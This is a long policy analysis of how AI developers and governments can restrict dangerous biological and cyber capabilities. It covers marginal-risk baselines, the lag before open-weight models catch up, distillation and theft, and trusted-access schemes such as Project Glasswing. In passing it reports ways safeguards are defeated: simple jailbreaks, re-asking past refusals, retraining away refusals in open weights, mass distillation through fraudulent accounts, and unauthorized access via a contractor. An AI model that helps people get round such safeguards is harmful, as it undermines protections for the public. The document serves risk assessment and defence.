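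Anterola and colleagues make the same point about biological weapons, where better information changes little while the physical steps remain very hard. They add that some steps have alternative routes, which makes them easier than they would be with only one. If a step has two independent routes that each work 10% of the time, someone who can try both succeeds 19% of the time, so an analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the adversary's chances.

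The chance of success is also often the wrong measure for a state. A programme that would probably succeed anyway still gains if it finishes in two years instead of five, needs fewer scientists, or produces something more harmful than it could have designed before. These changes may not raise the chance of success much, so the estimate should include time saved and harm per success.

Automated research helps a state more than a novice. An AI system that can propose and analyse hundreds of experiments is of little use to someone who can't carry out even one. A state with laboratories, staff and computing power can act on the proposals, and a shortage of specialists no longer slows it as much. Specialised biological design tools also favour experts, because someone has to build and test the designs they produce.

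Direct evidence on experts is much weaker than on novices. Hong and colleagues point to recent demonstrations in which AI systems sped up trained researchers, who can recognise bad suggestions and ask better questions. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, describes information that saves even experts substantial time. METR's essay calls for trials of expert teams but warns that these trials will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

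For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares attackers of different skill in nine scenarios. It tentatively estimates that the AI systems of the time increased risk in seven of them, through all four factors in its models: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage done. In these estimates, AI did not consistently help amateurs more than skilled attackers, or the reverse.

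### What Anthropic could not rule out

In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, an admission Zhang cites in his study of adversary profiles. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic had tested several versions from different points in training, including some without safety training, and based its assessment on the highest score that any version achieved.

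Evaluators can estimate what a novice would gain by recruiting similar people and testing whether those who fail without the model succeed with it. A state programme's gain is harder to estimate because evaluators would have to know what its scientists can already do, which the state keeps secret. Anthropic warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be "difficult or impossible" with its existing methods, but failing to rule out a capability does not show that a model has it.

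The company's later statements are hard to compare with this one because its upper threshold changed from state programmes to expert-backed teams. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Opus 4.7, in which the company conceded that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic argued that this reading missed the risks it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording.

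According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the company-policy tracker ConductAtlas, a model reaches the revised threshold if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic described the revision as a clarification. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reported in October that the company's new leading model, Opus 5.5, did not reach the upper threshold. Anthropic nevertheless gave it broader safeguards than its weaker models have, and these safeguards also limit access to dual-use biology research. The company treats all its recent models as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make known weapons.

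In February, Anthropic could not rule out that one model had reached the upper threshold, yet in October it placed a much stronger model below that threshold. Better tests may explain part of this, but the new wording also makes the threshold harder to reach, because replacing a leading specialist is much harder than helping one. The revised wording suits a private team that lacks such specialists. A state that employs them could gain a great deal from a model that falls well short of replacing them, so the October result does not answer the February question for states.

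### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that posed by what people can already get, including from other companies. If a freely downloadable model can already do everything a new model can, withholding the new one frustrates honest users and does very little to reduce risk.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, are an early example. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the models could become in the worst case if someone retrained them. Zhang reports that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical biological know-how and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, and it released the models.

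The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Compared with the Chinese open-weight models, gpt-oss added little for anyone able to download and run a model. OpenAI's closed model is a poor baseline for such a person, even though its score was similar, because they could reach it only through the company's safeguards. The baseline should be what this particular adversary could obtain and use without the release. Zhang notes that developers often struggle to agree on a shared baseline, so two of them can reach opposite conclusions about similar models.

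Critics also object that each release can seem to add little risk compared with the last while the total risk climbs. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 1%, and developers agree to withhold any model that would raise it by more than one percentage point compared with what is already available. If they then release ten models in turn, each adding half a point, every model passes and the chance of success reaches 6%. Two companies that release equally capable models in the same week can also each claim that their own model adds no risk because the other's is available.

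A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework measures how much a model helps a novice make known biological or chemical threats compared with the tools available in 2021. In the invented series, a limit of one point above the starting level would have stopped the third model. But once nine such models are freely available, withholding the tenth because of a fixed baseline does little to stop an attacker and still disadvantages the developer. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework also accounts for other developers' behaviour through the idea of marginal risk, so in practice it uses both fixed and moving baselines.

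A developer choosing whether to release one model needs the moving baseline, because it shows what that choice would change. A government deciding whether to screen DNA orders, or to set a common limit for all developers, needs the fixed baseline, because it has to manage the total risk. If nobody tracks the total, a series of defensible decisions can add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

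## Estimating how long the restriction will last

The baseline for marginal risk keeps rising because a capability that one developer withholds tends to reach other people. Someone can rebuild it at lower cost, or a rival can discover it independently, publish an open-weight model with the same capability, train its own model on the restricted model's answers, or steal the weights. The restriction lasts until the capability reaches the adversary it was meant to stop, by whichever route is fastest. An open-weight release ends the restriction for everyone, while theft by a foreign intelligence service may end it only for that state.

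### Falling costs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train when it first appears, and the cost then halves every eight months.

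| Time since the capability appeared | Halvings | Cost to train it again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1 billion |
| 2 years | 3 | $125 million |
| 4 years | 6 | $16 million |
| 6 years 8 months | 10 | $1 million |

In general:

months until an adversary can afford it = 8 × log₂(cost today ÷ adversary's budget)

Measured against RAND's budgets, the cost takes less than seven years to fall from the budget of a state's top-priority operation to that of a ten-person criminal syndicate. It would take a little over four years if the cost halved every 5 months, and nearly twelve if it halved every 14 months. If chips also got cheaper, so that a dollar bought twice as much computing power every two years, the overall cost would halve every six months and reach the syndicate's $1 million in five years. The syndicate would still need data and engineers able to do the training, so these figures are closer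 to the earliest possible dates than to forecasts.

All of this concerns training a model from scratch, which a small group rarely has to do because it can download a trained model and pay only to run it. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the performance of the best models within a year.

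### Rivals and open weights

Leading developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and buy similar chips, so they often reach a capability at about the same time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both among the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen. Neither company could have kept that level of ability rare by restricting only its own model.

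The more developers have a capability, the more likely one of them is to publish it. Suppose each has a 5% chance of releasing its model's weights in any month. If only one developer has the capability, the chance that it stays unpublished for six months is 0.95^6, or about 74%. If five have it and decide independently, the chance is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can judge a model too dangerous for open release while another publishes a similar one with minimal evaluation. Government review may not cover the second company's model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risk has so far left out open models.

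The best available measure of how long a restriction on public access lasts is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an equally capable open-weight model. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May 2026 with the leading models of earlier dates, and found an average lag of four months in general ability. This counts an open model as caught up if it is not significantly worse than the older leader. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

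Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short, single-skill tasks, they matched closed models released four and five months earlier. On a long simulated attack against a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with a closed model from February 2026 on hacking and one from December 2025 overall.

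Later measurements are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in October. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a Chinese model whose weights were released in November with a model Anthropic launched in June.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
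| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December | Hacking | About 5 months |

These figures may be too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, which hides part of their lead.

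A developer that withholds a hacking capability today should plan on about half a year before the public can download something similar. AISI's results cover only hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to other abilities. Nobody has published a comparable series for help with biological weapons, so it is much less certain how long a restriction there would last.

Once the weights are public, they are cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the older closed models they resembled. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

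### Distillation and theft

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, requires only accounts on the public service. If a developer blocks a company or its country, the company may open accounts under other names.

Anthropic's statement *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, from February 2026, accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month, Google also reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. These counts and attributions come from the companies themselves, which compete with the developers that distillation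 helps.

Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a number a busy programmer could easily reach in ordinary work. The pattern is visible only to someone who can link the accounts. Stronger security around the weights would have made no difference, because the rivals used the same service as paying customers. A developer that wants to slow such rivals has to check who its customers are and look for coordinated use, measures usually associated with keeping out amateurs.

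It is unclear how much distillation shortens the lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found a new Moonshot model significantly worse at hacking than the latest closed models, and The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation might explain the weaker performance. That would make sense if a distilled model learns mainly from the outputs the original's safeguards allow, because those safeguards would then limit the copy too. But Moonshot's next version caught up with Anthropic's June model within months, so any such limit was temporary.

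The timing of theft is harder to predict, because it can happen on the first day or never. A state that steals a model has reasons to keep it to itself, so the public may not get the capability any sooner. If the thief is a criminal who sells copies, or an insider who believes everyone should have the model, the theft soon has the same effect as an open release. A developer should therefore estimate separately for each adversary how long a restriction will last. Stolen research methods lose their value at a different rate from stolen weights, because each method is useful only until rivals find it or something better.

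### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

A six-month lag can mean success or failure, depending on the purpose of the restriction. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target, such as keeping one country's developers ahead of another's, concerns the best models at any given time. A fixed-capability target concerns one ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which is just as dangerous after better models exist.

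If the lag stays at six months, a developer with a frontier target can remain ahead indefinitely by advancing as its rivals do, but anyone with a fixed-capability target fails after six months, when that capability becomes public. Training the best model also becomes more expensive every year, so fewer organisations can afford it and a government can watch them fairly easily. But reaching last year's level becomes cheaper, so the number of organisations to watch keeps growing.

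Toner puts the prevention of terrorist misuse firmly among the fixed-capability targets. Some people respond that the frontier is what matters even here, because defenders can use the best model against attackers who have older ones. She accepts that this will work to some extent in some cases. However, a better model helps only if defenders act on its findings. A software company can install a fix overnight, but a hospital may need years to replace old equipment.

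### The dispute over nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for keeping dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It argues that major powers can deter each other but that rogue actors are too unpredictable to deter, so governments have to limit what these actors can do. It proposes tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium, securing model weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, and requiring safeguards on AI services. It also calls for an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

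The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear materials from third parties because their spread would have endangered both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same self-interest to lead the United States and China to cooperate. They also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance. Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects that inspectors can count.

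Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier and that somebody would attempt them, but she argues that trying to prevent access over the long term would fail and would restrict people's freedom. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive every year while stopping fewer people.

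The correlation with computing power does not answer this objection, because it shows that larger training runs produce better models, not that a given ability will always need the same number of chips. Controls on chip sales can slow a rival that wants hundreds of thousands of chips, and Toner finds them much more realistic for that purpose, but they do little about a group that needs only eight.

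Toner describes Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent access indefinitely, and most of their measures have no end date. But they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and write that it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Both sides recommend stockpiling protective equipment and strengthening critical infrastructure. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and she suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two.

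The remaining disagreement is about what to do if the delay ends before the defences are ready. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep adding layers of control, and can argue that even imperfect controls are worthwhile when a release cannot be undone and a single attack could kill millions. Toner would put the effort into the defences, because the controls would have to cover more people each year while providing less benefit.

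An agreement not to release open-weight models could delay a small group's access to a dangerous capability by years. Without one, the capability may become public about six months after it appears. If every developer able to train such a model agreed not to publish it, a small group might have to wait until it could afford the training itself, which took more than six years in the cost example. At the start, this requires the cooperation of only a few companies. After two years, though, training costs $125 million, many more companies can pay for it, and a single refusal is enough to end the agreement. The case for an agreement is therefore strongest soon after the capability appears, and strongest for biology, where the harm could be greatest and vaccines and other defences take years to build.

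### Using the adaptation buffer

Toner proposes instead treating the lag as an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability, when defenders know what is coming and can prepare. For example, she suggests warning infrastructure operators and helping them improve their security, building the best models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and expanding disease monitoring. She leaves the actual list to specialists.

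The buffer is long enough if:

warning before the capability appears + lag before it becomes public ≥ time defenders need

If a hospital network needs 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment and the lag is six months, it needs a year's warning. Toner therefore proposes that developers lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the capability or by forecasting it earlier, for instance by running trials of how much their models help novices. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

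The restriction on Mythos Preview is the clearest real case. Anthropic gave the model to selected cyber defenders in April 2026, expecting other developers to match it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which can also build sophisticated attacks on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding that the capability spread so quickly does not make Anthropic's own restriction look good.

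Five months was enough to find thousands of flaws, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Attackers can also use the fix to locate the flaw. In a study published in October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Defenders can therefore lose part of the buffer before users install a published fix.

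That month also brought so many disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) calls it the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but he also takes reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The number of disclosures doesn't show whether he is right, because it rises when either defenders or attackers search harder.

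Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Since attackers can choose their targets, the speed of the slowest important defender probably matters more than the average speed.

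Toner doubts that adaptation will be enough if AI advances very quickly. Society might face several new threats at once, along with economic disruption and international conflict, within a few years. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. These possibilities weaken her case for relying on defences, but they hardly strengthen the case for controls, because faster progress also shortens the time that any control on a fixed capability lasts.

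### What to write down at the start

A developer or government that begins a restriction should record how long it expects the restriction to last, what defenders will do in the meantime, and what would end it. Otherwise the restriction may continue after it has stopped protecting anyone, or end because a competitor's release makes it hard to justify commercially.

An estimate of how long a restriction will last should name an adversary, give a range, and state how the restriction will most likely end. For a hacking capability withheld from the public in late 2026, a reasonable entry would be "four to seven months, ending with an open-weight release". The entry for a leading state might be "unknown, possibly already over", in which case the developer should not count on the restriction against that state.

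The plan for defenders should list each task, who will do it and by when, and who will receive early access. It should measure how many are protected, such as the share of hospitals that have installed a fix, since the number of flaws found can rise while everyone remains exposed. If the work will take two years and the restriction will last six months, the plan should cover how people will manage during the remaining eighteen months.

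A restriction can end in success or failure, and the record should give a test for each. It has succeeded when the defences are in place and wider access would add little risk, and it has failed when the adversary can get an equivalent capability elsewhere. An independent body such as AISI or CAISI can check for failure by testing new open-weight models as they appear. In both cases the developer can usually open access, but after a failure it also has to warn the defenders who were relying on the remaining time. The record should also schedule reviews, perhaps every three months while the lag is this short, and require anyone seeking an extension to show which adversary the restriction is still stopping.

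## Keeping a capability from the general public

A developer that wants to keep a capability from most people for a few months can train the model to refuse certain requests, withhold the model entirely, or use a control between these extremes. The adversary here has an ordinary customer account, a small budget and no access to the company's servers. Stricter controls stop more of these adversaries but also hinder more honest users, so a developer should normally choose the mildest control that will last until defences are ready.

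### Refusals and classifiers

The mildest control is a trained refusal, which the developer creates by rewarding the model for declining harmful requests during training. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and it stops people who ask openly and then give up. It does much less against someone willing to keep rephrasing the request. Failures are also hard to detect, because nothing raises an alarm when the model answers.

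Classifiers add a second check that doesn't depend on the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited ones, acceptable ones close to the prohibited ones, and plainly acceptable ones. It then generated artificial examples of each and used them to train the classifiers, which are language models, to block the prohibited uses and allow the rest. The classifiers check requests and answers in real time, and at first they covered only biological weapons.

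Anthropic did not aim to block every dangerous fact. The experts it consulted thought that a model could contribute most by helping with long projects over many conversations, which makes even an imperfect classifier useful. If a classifier catches half of all harmful questions and a project needs twenty answers, the chance that all twenty questions get through on the first try is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. The developer still has to act on the attempts it catches, because someone who can keep asking will eventually succeed. The calculation does not hold for a universal jailbreak, which gets all twenty questions through with one trick, so Anthropic concentrates on making such jailbreaks hard to find.

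The main drawbacks are wrongly blocked requests and extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the research behind this system, reported a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals on real traffic and about 24% more computation. In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers described a redesigned version with a refusal rate of 0.05% and roughly 1% more computation.

Averages like these don't show which users are refused most. If one request in 2,000 came from a virologist, a classifier could block every virologist's request and still refuse only 0.05% of requests overall. When Fable 5 launched, the overall share of diverted sessions was low, but biologists and chemists were disproportionately affected.

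A developer usually learns only afterwards that a classifier has failed. Anthropic runs slower, more accurate monitors over stored conversations, pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and has specialist firms watch public forums and black markets for them. When it learns of a jailbreak, it can generate many variations and retrain the classifier on them, which it expects to take days to weeks. The retrained classifier works best against attacks that resemble the known one. This monitoring also reduces customers' privacy, because the developer has to keep their conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for its current restricted model, gives a default retention period of 30 days.

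### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks provide information that a request lacks, such as whether it comes from a criminal or from a penetration tester hired by a company to attack its own systems. Requiring an email address and a payment card stops hardly anyone. Requiring a passport and a live photograph makes it harder for banned users to return, and it deters people who don't want their names attached to what they ask. It also excludes honest users who lack documents or need to stay anonymous, and it leaves the developer with sensitive records to protect. A common sign that the checks have failed is a set of accounts under different names that behave alike.

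Trusted access uses similar checks to give some customers more than the public gets. Under the scheme Anthropic described in 2025, the company exempts vetted organisations from particular classifiers but continues to monitor their use and can switch the classifiers back on. An amateur with no employer, clients or record in the field has little chance of approval. But a criminal who steals an approved user's login, or a dishonest employee of an approved firm, can do everything the developer allows the firm to do. This misuse is hard to notice because it looks like the firm's ordinary work.

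Customers can also receive a model's results without being able to prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of weaknesses with suggested fixes. The customer cannot tell the model to build an attack. A developer can safely offer such a tool to many more organisations, but the tool does only the jobs its designers planned for. The developer also relies on customers to scan only their own code, since an attacker could use a list of weaknesses in somebody else's code.

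### Staged release and withholding

Staged release makes everyone wait, so the developer doesn't have to judge individuals. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence and security institute RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI published successive versions of its early language model GPT-2. OpenAI wanted to give people time to study the effects of each version before it released the next.

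In a staged release, the developer can stop if problems appear at an early stage, but some problems take longer to appear than the stage lasts. A three-month trial won't reveal a weapons project that takes a year. If the developer publishes model weights at each stage, it can cancel the next stage but cannot recall weights it has already published.

Withholding a model keeps it from every outside customer, including people who would have used it to find and fix flaws before attackers found them with another company's model. The developer loses the sales but can still use the model internally. Someone could still steal the weights, and employees or contractors could misuse the model. Withholding has clearly failed once outsiders are using the model or a rival sells an equivalent.

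### What survives when the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights removes every check that runs on the developer's servers. Only the model's trained refusals remain, and a user can train those away at little cost. Özcan and colleagues add that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt the model to their own work.

A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing documents on the subject from its training data. A jailbreak or light retraining then has no hidden knowledge to bring out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also withstood retraining on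 up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, whereas earlier methods applied to finished models had mostly failed within a few dozen training steps.

Three hundred million tokens is about 2,500 books. A lone amateur would struggle to collect that much relevant text, and someone with the expertise to select it would need the model less. But a state programme already has the documents and the specialists, so filtering would probably delay it only a little. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool, so filtering protects best against a person who doesn't already have the right papers. These models were small, and a much larger one might infer some of what its training data left out.

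Filtering also works poorly for restricting hacking ability. Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. A developer could hardly remove that ability without removing the skills that make the model worth buying, and a filtered model would also be worse at cyber defence. To restrict an ability like this, the developer has to control who uses the model.

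### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it would not put on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

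Anthropic gave the model to a group of defenders under the name Project Glasswing. The launch partners included the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They were to use it for defensive work on their own and open-source systems, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

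By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. A partner bank used the new model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

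Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. That is a good rate for an automated tool, but a volunteer who received the unchecked list would still spend time on about one false report in eleven and find many others overrated.

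In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the industries that gained better coverage. For most of the new partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

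SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group in a private online forum gained access to the restricted model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) added that the group got in partly because one of its members was a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, did.

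No harm from this group has been reported, and a restriction on broad access can still work if a handful of curious people get in. But the same route would have worked for a criminal who knew the same contractor. Anthropic had chosen its partners for the importance of their software, which is little indication of how well a vendor controls its contractors' accounts.

### Trusted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

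In October 2026, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into an expanded version of its Cyber Verification Program. Until then, the program had reduced the safeguards on less capable models for vetted security workers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
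| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. For the two upper tiers, they must also attest to background checks, control of their staff's devices, and sign-in methods that resist phishing. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the top tier together. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data, and warns that some requests from approved users will still be wrongly blocked.

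OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, two months before Glasswing. In April, OpenAI added access tiers with stricter checks for stronger capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this effort to reach many defenders with Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access OpenAI had by May, using one published software flaw. The ordinary model refused to write a program that demonstrates the flaw and offered defensive help instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the program but would not run it against a live system. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing, wrote the program and ran it against a live system. OpenAI had trained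 that version mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable, so users who passed the extra vetting got a model that refused fewer requests.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports an internal OpenAI test in which the model for vetted users completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests and the standard model completed 1.5%. Without a jailbreak, the standard model therefore gives very little help with such work, even to a qualified researcher who hasn't passed the checks. The test measured which requests each model would complete, so it can't show how much a determined attacker would gain by getting approval dishonestly.

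OpenAI later became stricter with its strongest models. In August, its Daybreak programme, which now includes trusted access, added a second tier that offers partners a more advanced model, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In November, OpenAI launched GPT‑6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model can find and validate exploitable flaws and is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, writes that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of concern that it could be misused.

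Anthropic and OpenAI ended up with similar systems. Anthropic started with about 50 organisations and widened access as it developed safeguards, while OpenAI started with broad verification and then added a smaller group with greater access.

### The argument for a head start

Both programmes are examples of differential access, which means providing access in a way that helps defenders more than attackers. The argument for it is that any restriction is short-lived, so its main value is the time it gives defenders to use the capability before attackers get it. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Refusing access to everyone would waste that time and could leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers who had stolen a model or adapted an open one.

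Shared software also gives defenders an advantage of scale. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it protects everyone who installs the update, including people who have never heard of Mythos. So it makes sense to start with organisations whose code many others depend on, even if most of them are large.

The weakness in the argument is that an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a system has ten flaws that a new model could find, and defenders fix each with 90% probability before attackers get the model. If the fixes are independent, defenders would fix all ten flaws in only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of such systems, leaving about 65% open to attack. If they fixed each flaw with 99% probability, about 90% of the systems would have none left. Much of the benefit comes from finishing the work, so a head start that ends halfway through may achieve less than the number of fixed flaws suggests.

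### Who gets left out

Selective access gives developers power over the companies they select. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company with access can find flaws and build products that a competitor without it may be unable to match. Developers also profit from selling a scarce product, so they have a reason to keep access selective for longer than safety requires.

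RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiers but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what someone who is denied access can do about it. Anthropic's October rules address part of this by listing the evidence each kind of applicant needs and letting rejected applicants try again after seven days. But the company still makes the decision, and established firms can satisfy the rules more easily. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. These requirements help exclude front companies but also shut out honest start-ups.

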